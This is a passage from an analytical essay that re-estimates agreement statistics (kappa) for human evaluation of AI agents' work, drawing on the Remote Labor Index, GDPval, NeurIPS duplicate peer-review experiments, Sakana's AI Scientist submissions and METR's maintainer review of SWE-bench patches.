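#### Estimating kappa from the published figures

The published percentages are enough to put rough limits on kappa. The estimates that follow are a reconstruction, not results from Mazeika and colleagues.

The six automation rates average 1.75%, so at least two of the three evaluators accepted an average of 1.75% of the deliverables. If the 94.4% agreement rate is pairwise, 5.6% of pairs disagreed. Two of the three pairs disagree whenever the evaluators split, so they split on 5.6% × 3/2 = 8.4% of deliverables. If 94.4% is the share of unanimous verdicts, they split on 5.6%.

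The remaining unknown is how the evaluators voted on the deliverables that passed. At one extreme, all of these passed by two votes to one. At the other, all passed unanimously, and in every split vote one evaluator accepted the deliverable and the other two rejected it.

Take pairwise agreement and two-to-one votes. Two evaluators accepted 1.75% of deliverables, and one evaluator accepted a further 8.4% − 1.75% = 6.65%. The average evaluator therefore accepted (2 × 1.75% + 6.65%) / 3 = 3.4% of the work. Two random raters with that acceptance rate would disagree 6.5% of the time. The actual evaluators disagreed 5.6% of the time, so kappa is 1 − 5.6/6.5, or about 0.14. This version of kappa uses one acceptance rate for all the evaluators, because their individual rates are unknown. The same steps give the other three cases:

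| Meaning of 94.4% | Votes on work that passed | Average evaluator accepts | Kappa | Chance that a second evaluator confirms an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | All 2 to 1 | 3.4% | 0.14 | 17% |
| Pairwise agreement | All 3 to 0 | 4.6% | 0.36 | 38% |
| Unanimous verdicts | All 2 to 1 | 2.5% | 0.22 | 24% |
| Unanimous verdicts | All 3 to 0 | 3.6% | 0.46 | 48% |

The 94.4% agreement figure corresponds to a kappa between 0.14 and 0.36 if it measures pairwise agreement, and between 0.22 and 0.46 if it is the share of unanimous verdicts. The evaluators agreed more often than chance would predict, but by much less than 94.4% suggests.

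The last column is probably easier to interpret than kappa. On this benchmark, a second evaluator would have agreed with an acceptance less than half the time in every case, but with a rejection 97% or 98% of the time.

The authors rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had marked as good enough, so the published 1.75% may be lower than the evaluators' own majority rate. If that rate was really 3%, the pairwise range would rise to between 0.23 and 0.49. A figure caption also refers to "2 to 3 evaluations" per project, which suggests that a third evaluator sometimes judged the work only when the first two disagreed. That would leave the pairwise range unchanged as long as the evaluators were interchangeable.

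#### How much this affects the results

The main conclusion, that these agents failed almost everything, holds even with a low kappa. Even if a single vote had been enough to pass, the average acceptance rate would have been only about 10% in the most generous of the four cases. The study's check of the acceptances also offers some protection against the verdicts that evaluators were least likely to repeat.

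The check on rejections is weaker. Two authors judged 50 randomly chosen projects, found no wrongful rejections, and calculated with 95% confidence that the false negative rate is at most 5.8%. That figure is an upper bound on the share of *rejections* that were wrong. It is weak evidence about sensitivity, the share of acceptable work that evaluators accepted, because at the published acceptance rate 50 random deliverables would include only about one acceptable one. If 5.8% of rejections were wrong, evaluators would have rejected more than three acceptable deliverables for each one they accepted.

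#### Comparisons between two agents

Evaluators also compared pairs of agents, choosing one deliverable, the other, or neither. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and opposite answers 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance level of 33% and conclude that evaluators nearly always agreed on the direction of preference.

Both claims depend on how often evaluators chose the middle option, "neither". Chance agreement is 33% only if all three answers are equally common. Two raters who independently choose "neither" two-thirds of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other two answers at random, would agree on 50% of comparisons and give opposite answers on fewer than 6%. Newer models generally came out ahead, so the evaluators were evidently responding to real differences, but the 5.9% figure is weak evidence of that.

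#### Agreement as agents improve

Mazeika and colleagues expect raters to agree less often on whether to accept deliverables as the deliverables become more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Judging a close case is harder than rejecting a corrupted file, but agreement would probably fall even if the evaluators remained equally skilled, because raters agree by chance less often as the acceptance rate rises from a low level. Two raters who each accept 2.9% of deliverables at random agree 94.4% of the time. At 15.8%, the best agent's acceptance rate in July 2026, they agree 73% of the time. A later version of the benchmark could therefore report 85% agreement and still have better verdicts than the original.

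### GDPval

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt 220 tasks three times. Three experts from the relevant occupation then compared each attempt with a professional's work, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The deliverables were unlabeled, but some contained clues that could identify the model. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude's often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

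The 71% is not simply the share of identical verdicts. According to the paper's appendix, a grader's score is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is one minus the distance between their scores:

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Each pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they are opposite, and one half if one grader called a tie and the other had a preference. Averaging these scores over pairs and then over deliverables gives 70.8%. The share of identical verdicts is lower than that if any pair received half credit, and otherwise equal to it.

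The chance level follows from the same definition. If random graders prefer the model with probability w, prefer the human with probability l, and declare a tie with probability t, their expected agreement is 1 − 2wl − t(1 − t). Three plausible mixtures give:

| Random graders' verdicts | Agreement by chance | Correction of 70.8% for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Model 50%, human 50%, no ties | 50% | 0.42 |
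| Model, human and tie one-third each | 56% | 0.34 |
| Model 30%, human 70%, no ties | 58% | 0.30 |

The 71% agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, well inside the range estimated for the Remote Labor Index. Because kappa shifts with the base rate, this doesn't prove that the two groups of raters were equally good, but it removes the reason for thinking that the Remote Labor Index's raters were far better.

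Kappa and alpha can be adapted fairly easily to ordered scores, though Patwardhan and colleagues consider them "less directly applicable" to their data because of the ordering. Krippendorff gives a version of alpha for ordered scores, and James describes a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. On a three-point scale with evenly spaced weights, this kappa gives the same partial credit as GDPval, so correcting for chance agreement requires only the proportions of wins, ties and losses.

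Correcting for chance agreement would be particularly useful when comparing models. GDPval reports that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Graders who chose at random, preferring GPT-4o at that rate and never declaring a tie, would agree 78% of the time, so a high agreement rate for GPT-4o would not by itself show that experts found its work easier to judge. The 66% agreement between GDPval's automated grader and the experts needs the same correction.

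GDPval graders pick the better of two deliverables, which is different from deciding whether to accept one, since the loser may still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred the model's work. Two experts could disagree about the winner even though both would accept either deliverable, or agree about the winner but disagree about whether it was good enough to use. The 71% agreement on winners therefore doesn't measure how often experts would agree on whether to accept a deliverable.

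### Training raters to agree

When kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is too low, the natural remedy is to have the raters discuss the cases they disagreed on and write rules for future ratings. This raises agreement, but whether it also makes the verdicts more accurate depends on the rules.

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested how well researchers agree when they rate chatbot replies in separate pairs. Every pair started from the same one-sentence definitions and rated replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two of the pairs rated 50 replies, discussed their differences for up to half an hour, and rated the same replies again in a new order, repeating this until their average kappa reached 0.7. They then did the same with new replies. Both pairs reached the target, but people in different pairs agreed less with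 one another than with their own partners.

Recordings of the discussions explain much of the gap. For information content, one pair decided to reward specific replies, while the other counted sentences and checked the facts. Both rules are defensible readings of "the amount of information conveyed by an output", and someone who saw only one pair's kappa would have no reason to suspect there was another reading.

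Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to online workers. They included four more pairs of researchers, who had discussed their ratings but never rated the same replies twice, and who had all fallen short of 0.7. For these four sets of guidelines, the workers' average kappas were:

| Quality rated | Same guidelines | Different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
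| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The gap is small for appropriateness, which every team had understood in roughly the same way, and larger for the two vaguer qualities, so separate training is less of a problem where people already share a concept. The raters were the paper's co-authors and they rated short replies, so the gap may be quite different for architectural models or financial reports. But "a reasonable client would accept this" seems at least as open to interpretation as "humanlike".

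Lee and colleagues cite an even sharper split in SummEval, a project on evaluating text summaries. Online workers agreed reasonably well with one another, and experts agreed well with one another, but the workers' ratings were uncorrelated with the experts'. At least one group was consistently measuring something other than what the researchers wanted, and the researchers could not have detected this from the agreement within that group.

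The evaluators on the Remote Labor Index all studied the same videos and documents, which included a list of common AI failures, such as handing in an ordinary image when the client had asked for an editable vector graphic. This guidance probably made their verdicts more accurate as well as more uniform. But the 94.4% agreement was among people whom one team had trained in its own idea of a reasonable client. James warns that high agreement can also result from oversimplified or biased guidelines, or from tight deadlines that encourage superficial judgments. A more demanding test would be to give a second team the same one-sentence standard, let it write its own instructions and train its own evaluators, and compare the two teams' verdicts on the same deliverables.

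## What duplicate peer review reveals about accept and reject decisions

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees and compared their decisions. The committee members were researchers who wrote reviews, read the authors' replies and discussed the papers, so they probably took more care than most people who give acceptance judgments. Even so, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

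### Two committees, one set of papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the 2014 experiment they ran as the conference's program chairs. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and gave both groups the same 170 papers, 166 of which completed the process. Each paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps make the decision. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates, and Cortes and Lawrence can't rule out that some chairs were slightly lenient with those papers.

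By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers and hid the duplication from area chairs as well as reviewers. The results barely changed:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
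| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The kappas correct agreement for chance and can be calculated from the counts. In 2014 the committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74.1%. Two committees that accepted 43 and 44 papers at random would have agreed on 61.3% on average, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33.

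Before the 2014 results came out, one chair predicted that the committees would disagree on 20% of papers and the other predicted 25%, while the median guess in an online forecast was around 30%. The actual figure of 26% was therefore not very surprising. People were shocked that the other committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers, although this is the same result in another form. If committees disagree on a share *d* of papers and accept a share *a* on average, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejects is *d*/(2*a*). For 2021 that is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227) = 51%. At a conference that accepted half its submissions, the same rate of disagreement would mean that the other committee rejected only 23% of the accepted papers.

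The 2021 figures depend on how one counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count them as papers that neither committee accepted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out, which raises the split rate to 26.6%. It also raises the chance that a rejected paper would be accepted on a second review from 14.9% to 18.0%, and lowers kappa to 0.31. Counting the withdrawn papers as agreed rejections is reasonable, since authors were more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, but no committee decided on them.

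Some authors also wrote careful replies only for the copy with the better scores, which could have made the committees look less consistent than they were. In 50 cases the authors commented on just one copy, but only two of those papers were eventually accepted, so these cases can't account for many of the 203 splits.

Committees could also flag papers for an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the 882 duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The committees therefore agreed on 95.6% of the papers, slightly higher than the Remote Labor Index's 94.4%, but kappa was 0.11.

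### What the committees said about the splits

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of the split papers and asked what they thought. The organisers received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

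The comments described several reasons why the committees reached different decisions. Sometimes one committee had felt more generous. Sometimes experts disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how much a limitation mattered. In other cases, one committee had found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Overlooking an incorrect proof is a mistake, but experts can disagree about value without making one.

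It's hard to say how many of the splits came from oversights. The organisers planned to publish any paper that at least one committee accepted, unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers for that reason. But a committee can also miss a serious flaw that isn't fatal. Survey respondents may also have been more diligent than those who didn't respond, and both committees responded for only 18 papers.

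The reviewers seem to have mostly noticed different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used language models to split the 2021 reviews into separate claims. Only 34% of the claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the distinct issues were each raised by a single reviewer. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that would eventually come up if more and more reviewers were added from the same pool.

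They also found that the paper clearly refuted 18% of the claims that could be checked against it. A language model checked the claims against the final version of each paper. Authors may have added the missing material after review, so some of these criticisms were probably fair when the reviewers wrote them.

The committees therefore gave the same verdict on 77% of the papers but mostly criticised different things. Evaluators of AI agents often report how many deliverables failed and why, and the reasons may be less repeatable than the verdicts. This matters less for corrupted files, which anyone can identify, than for faults such as poor structure or weak analysis.

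### The threshold model

Cortes and Lawrence explain the 2014 result with a simple model of the scores, which reviewers gave on a scale from 1 to 10. It treats the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

The term f_i is the paper's shared quality, the part of the score common to all reviewers. The offset b_j is how generous or severe reviewer j is in general, and ε_ij is reviewer j's own opinion of paper i, which other reviewers don't share. The three terms are independent and normally distributed.

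Fitting the model to around 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offsets and 1.27 for individual opinion. The conference corrected scores for the offsets before making decisions. Individual opinion accounts for about half of the variance in the corrected scores (1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27)).

The f_i that Cortes and Lawrence call "objective quality" is only what reviewers' judgments have in common. If all reviewers preferred papers with long reference lists, that preference would count as quality. Similarly, what the model treats as individual opinion includes expertise and mistakes as well as taste.

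To turn scores into decisions, the model accepts every paper above a line. The simplest case has one reviewer per committee. The two scores for a paper then share its quality but not the reviewers' opinions, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the two scores in standard units and t is the line, the chance that the second reviewer accepts a paper that the first accepted is

P(Z₁ > t and Z₂ > t) / P(Z₁ > t)

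With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 48% when the line lets through a quarter of the papers. The table also shows stricter lines, and a correlation of 0.75, which is what the model predicts if each committee averages three reviewers:

| Acceptance rate | Accepted again if decisions are random | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 48% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 51% |
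| 2.5% | 2.5% | 18% | 38% |

A stricter acceptance threshold makes acceptances harder to repeat, because a paper that clears it has usually been lucky as well as good. A second reviewer sees the same quality but has no reason to share the first reviewer's enthusiasm. The 2021 committees showed this pattern when they chose which accepted papers would also get a talk. One chose 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists, a kappa of 0.08. Some of the disagreement arose because the organisers also considered how much a talk would interest a broad audience.

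Reviewers disagree most often on papers near the acceptance line. If each reviewer accepts a paper with probability *p*, two reviewers split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a paper whose shared quality is exactly on the line, *p* is 50% and two reviewers split half the time. If its quality is one standard deviation of individual opinion above the line, *p* is 84% and they split 27% of the time. At two standard deviations, *p* is 98% and they split 4% of the time. The split rates are the same for papers equally far below the line.

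The 2021 data roughly fit this. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down. If an acceptance and a rejection count as consistent whenever at least one was marked, the split rate falls from 23% to 16%. But being borderline doesn't explain every split, since for 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

#### What averaging fails to fix

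The model overestimates how much adding reviewers improves agreement between committees. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated three reviewers per paper, they found that a second committee would be expected to accept about 62% of the papers the first accepted. The actual second committee accepted about 50%. They considered this compatible with the model because so few papers were accepted that the true figure could have been anywhere between 38% and 64%. But the 2021 experiment was much larger, and Huang puts its 95% interval at 43% to 55%, which excludes 62%.

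The two committees' average scores were also only moderately correlated, at 0.55 in 2014 (standard error 0.065) and 0.59 in 2021. For two averages of three reviewers, the model predicts 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. Both correlations are well below that and only slightly above 0.50, the model's prediction for two individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence take the 2014 correlation as support for the model, but they compare it with the 0.50 for individuals instead of the 0.75 for averages.

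Huang offers the plausible explanation that reviewers' scores move closer together after they see one another's opinions, and a model fitted to the final scores then treats this convergence as evidence about the paper. Huang's own model, fitted to public scores from another conference, similarly underestimates disagreement. With four reviewers per committee, it predicts that NeurIPS committees would split on 21.9% of decided papers, but they split on 26.6%.

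Another possible explanation is that area chairs add randomness. When Huang allows for this, the prediction rises to 25.7%. But area chairs can't account for the low correlation between the reviewers' scores, so convergence, or some difference between the two conferences, probably also contributes.

Discussion barely changed how closely the two committees agreed in 2021. The correlation between them was 0.575 before the discussion and 0.586 after it. If discussion helped reviewers find the right answer, the increase should have been larger. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of medical grant proposals whose title reports that panel discussion does not improve reliability. Discussion seems to increase agreement within a group more than between groups, as with the pairs of raters that Lee and colleagues trained.

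### Scores and later citations

Repeatable decisions can still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence looked for outside evidence about quality. Seven years after the conference, they compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few heavily cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

Among the 414 accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found no sign that those with higher scores had more influence. The correlation between score and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

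That conclusion may be too harsh on the reviewers. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and correlations shrink when the range of values is narrow. Height, for example, would correlate less with basketball skill in a test that included only professionals. Citations also measure influence, which reviewers were not asked to judge in the main score. Their separate yes-or-no judgments of a paper's potential impact did predict citations among accepted papers, though weakly, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later attracts readers.

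For AI agents, the closest equivalent is checking predictive validity by seeing whether clients go on to use accepted deliverables. Evaluators would also need to follow up some rejected ones to avoid the same narrow-range problem.

In a 2024 talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence also concludes that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. This makes sense for a conference, because an unlucky author can submit the paper elsewhere, whereas a prejudice shared by every committee would keep out a whole type of work. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an example from WSDM, another computing conference, in 2017. Reviewers who could see the authors' names were more favourable to famous authors and prestigious institutions than were reviewers of the same papers who could not.

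The argument is weaker for an acceptance rate, which random errors can also distort, as in the example of the 100 deliverables.

### Grants, journals and newer conferences

NeurIPS doesn't seem unusually inconsistent. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports that earlier studies found low-to-fair agreement between reviewers of manuscripts and grant proposals. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite similar research, including a 2010 meta-analysis of journal reviews by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel. Liu and colleagues cite work from 1981 and 2006 in which researchers repeated the review of grant proposals and found that the outcome depended on which reviewers a proposal happened to get.

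*Publishing Without Journals* also recounts an experiment in which journals received papers that they had already published. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the papers went out for review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". This is fairly weak evidence because the sample is so small. Journals that rejected 80% of papers at random would reject about seven of the nine on average, so the result is consistent with chance, but it is also consistent with reviewers who do somewhat better than chance.

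*AI as a peer reviewer* reports a more encouraging result, with human reviewers for a cardiology journal agreeing on 80% of 40 paired comparisons (kappa 0.54). However, the researchers chose 20 accepted and 20 rejected manuscripts, a balance that tends to raise kappa, and 40 comparisons leave a wide margin of error.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used a much larger dataset of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. It took pairs of papers where one had a higher reviewer score than the other, then checked whether scores from different reviewers ranked the two papers in the same order. They did 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers, so differences in how harshly reviewers score lowered the agreement. If scores followed a bell curve, 61% would imply a correlation of about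 0.34 between individual reviewers, compared with the 0.5 that Cortes and Lawrence estimated after correcting for harshness.

No major conference appears to have repeated the full experiment since 2021. In October 2026, Huang called the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements of how a different set of reviewers would change decisions. For ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, Huang estimates indirectly that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of decided papers from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The same method underestimated the disagreement at NeurIPS, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

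In a retrospective on its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) reports that someone leaked the identities of reviewers and authors during the discussion period. The organisers restored all scores to their earlier values, stopped the discussion and assigned new area chairs. They found that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years, and took this as a sign that the remedy had worked. But that relationship can stay the same even if many individual papers switch between acceptance and rejection, and only a second set of decisions on the same papers would show how many did.

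### From papers to agents' deliverables

The NeurIPS figures are a useful warning for agent evaluation because human evaluators of agents, like peer reviewers, are qualified people with limited time who have to give one overall verdict on complex work and weigh different kinds of faults against each other. Verdicts on the Remote Labor Index look about as repeatable as those at NeurIPS. The threshold model with a correlation of 0.5 implies that, at an acceptance rate of 2.5%, a second judge would confirm 18% of acceptances. The estimates for the Remote Labor Index ranged from 17% to 48%, at average acceptance rates of 2.5% to 4.6%.

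Some of the disagreement should be specific to research, however, because reviewers have to judge originality and importance without a brief to check against. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers may disagree partly because they weight rigour, clarity, originality and significance differently. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, summarised in Communications of the ACM, even co-authors, who know their papers best, disagreed about which of their joint papers was better around a third of the time. A bug report or a client's brief for a floor plan leaves less room for such differences, though a brief for a logo may not.

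Conference reviewers discuss submissions, while evaluators on the Remote Labor Index judged independently and then voted. Discussion did little for agreement between committees, so agent evaluations probably lose little by leaving it out. Independent votes also have the advantage of showing how much the raters actually disagree.

The biggest difference between conference review and agent evaluation is that conferences limit how many papers they accept. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so there are always many papers of similar quality just above and below the cutoff. An agent's deliverables don't compete with each other, so all of them could pass or all could fail. In the first Remote Labor Index results, most deliverables were far below the acceptance threshold, where raters rarely disagreed. Disagreement should become more common as more deliverables become borderline,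 and rarer again once most are clearly acceptable. The conference results are therefore a better guide to how often raters will disagree when agents succeed on a quarter or half of a benchmark than to how often they disagreed in 2025.

Rationing also helped keep the acceptance rate stable at NeurIPS. The two 2021 committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, or 23.4% and 22.1%, even though half of the individual acceptances were not repeatable. The conference's senior area chairs and program chairs adjusted decisions to keep standards similar across the conference. Nobody does this for two panels of freelancers judging an agent's work, so a more severe panel could report a much lower rate. Agent evaluators also have good reason to expect individual verdicts to be inconsistent, as they were at NeurIPS.

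As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest giving all reviewers the same checklist of points that software has already checked against the paper. In a small study, 20 people ranked papers with and without a checklist. Measured against the order that NeurIPS 2021 had given the papers, the checklist cut their average squared error from 0.48 to 0.22. A checklist could help evaluators make sure that everyone opens the 3D file. But reviewers may neglect whatever isn't on it, which would make their verdicts more consistent but move them away from what unaided reviewers think on average. In Liu and colleagues' theory, a checklist therefore helps only if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

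### AI-written papers under peer review

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners used peer review as an acceptance test for an AI agent. Their system, The AI Scientist, chose research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focused on the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

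One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance and higher than 55% of the human-written papers, according to Sakana AI. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, so it never received a final decision. Lu and colleagues say the organisers told them the workshop would in all likelihood have accepted it, though Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it.

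This was a milestone, since no human had edited the text or done the experiments. It is much weaker evidence of how often such a system produces acceptable work. People picked the most promising results at each stage and submitted what they thought were the best three papers, so one in three is not the system's acceptance rate. Even without this selection, it would be a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 91%.

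The NeurIPS experiments help show how much luck could have contributed. In 2021, 14.9% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other. If someone submits three papers that deserve rejection to a main conference, and each has that chance of getting in, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.851³, or 38%. With ten papers, it is 80%. These figures are probably too high for really bad papers, because the 14.9% is an average over everything that one committee rejected, including many near misses and some papers that deserved a place.

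For a workshop, however, 14.9% is far too low. This one accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, the threshold model with a correlation of 0.5 implies that a paper one panel would reject has a 48% chance of being accepted by another. Three such papers would have an 86% chance of at least one acceptance. One acceptance out of three is therefore weak evidence on its own that the accepted paper deserved it. The team's researchers also read the papers and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's, which adds a little more evidence.

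Another group had partly AI-written papers accepted to a different ICLR 2025 track, Tiny Papers. According to Sakana AI, which was not a neutral observer, reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted the papers anyway because it aimed to be inclusive. If that is right, the acceptances reflect the track's policy more than the quality of the work.

AI-written submissions have since become common. NeurIPS ran Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram scored about 64 of the 536 papers from 2025 (11.9%) as at least 90% AI-written, compared with about 415 of the 971 from 2026 (42.7%). False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise, because none of the 159 papers it checked from a conference held before ChatGPT's release scored 50% or higher. A person may still have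 supplied the argument in a paper that an AI wrote. But if many of these papers are weak and reviewers keep making mistakes at the same rate, more weak papers will be accepted by luck as more are submitted.

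## What acceptance rate human work itself receives

In 2021 the second NeurIPS committee accepted only about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If an AI agent had sent the second committee papers exactly as good as those, about 50% would have been accepted. A reader who expected good work to score 100% would have concluded that half of the agent's papers were bad, even though they were as good as the human papers that the first committee accepted.

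Evaluators need a human baseline to interpret an agent's acceptance rate. This baseline is the rate at which the same raters accept human work under the same conditions. It should use work that has already been shown to be good if evaluators want to know how often their raters accept good work (the raters' sensitivity). If they want to know whether an agent is as good as a typical professional, they need typical professional work, including first drafts and failures.

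### METR's maintainers and the patches their projects had merged

METR's maintainer study, published in March 2026, covers 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each a problem that a human developer had already fixed in a real project. Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They took the agents' patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

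The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 failed patches only as a check. In its main results, it assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches, a random half of the ones that had originally fixed these problems. All 47 pass the tests, and the projects had merged them. The maintainers accepted 32, or about 68%.

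METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, which it treats as the score for work as good as the merged human patches, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. On this adjusted scale, the agents' test pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

We can calculate the average rates from those two gaps. The adjustment narrows the gap by 10.7 points, and dividing by 0.68 raises any rate by about 47%, so the average raw acceptance rate was about 10.7 / 0.47 = 23%. About 58% of the agents' patches therefore passed the tests, while the maintainers accepted 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Among the agent patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted about 40%, compared with 68% of the human ones.

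The gap appeared in all three projects: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so these differences may reflect how strict those two people were as much as anything about the projects.

METR's treatment of the patches that failed the tests is less secure because it assumes that the tests rarely reject good work. METR assumed this partly because engineers had screened the benchmark for that fault. OpenAI, which organised the screening, had them review 1,699 problems, but its later audit still found flawed tests in about 16% of the benchmark's problems. In METR's own check of 31 failed patches, which covered 27 problems, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one problem. Even if they would have accepted a tenth of all the failed patches, the average raw rate would rise only from 23% to 27% and the adjusted gap would shrink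 from 24 points to 18, so the tests would still overstate how much of the work was mergeable.

#### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR considers poor quality the least serious of these.

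The reasons patches failed show some progress that is not visible in the acceptance rate. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers more often found that its passing patches did not solve the problem.

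#### Whether the gap is growing

METR also found that, on the adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. With a standard error of 5.5, that difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Counting only models that were the best available at release reduces it to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn the trend was reversed. METR regards the result as suggestive at most.

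Without the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year, with a standard error of 4.6, but a gap in percentage points can widen even when the tests are as informative as ever. If maintainers always accept 40% of the patches that pass, then every 10-point rise on the tests brings a 4-point rise in acceptances, and the gap grows by 6 points. METR's figures imply that the agents gained about 28 points a year on the tests and 13 in raw acceptances. If maintainers had accepted a constant 40% of passing patches, acceptances would have risen by about 11 points a year, so there is no sign that they became less willing to accept patches that had passed.

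A similar problem affects METR's estimate of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes measured by the tests and 8 minutes measured by the maintainers' verdicts. METR seems to have fitted the 8-minute figure to the raw verdicts, without adjusting for how often the maintainers accepted human work. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a 50% acceptance rate is about three-quarters of the human rate, and some of the difference between the two horizons comes from strictness that the maintainers also applied to human work. METR also warns that the tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for stable estimates.

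### Why the maintainers rejected a third of the human patches

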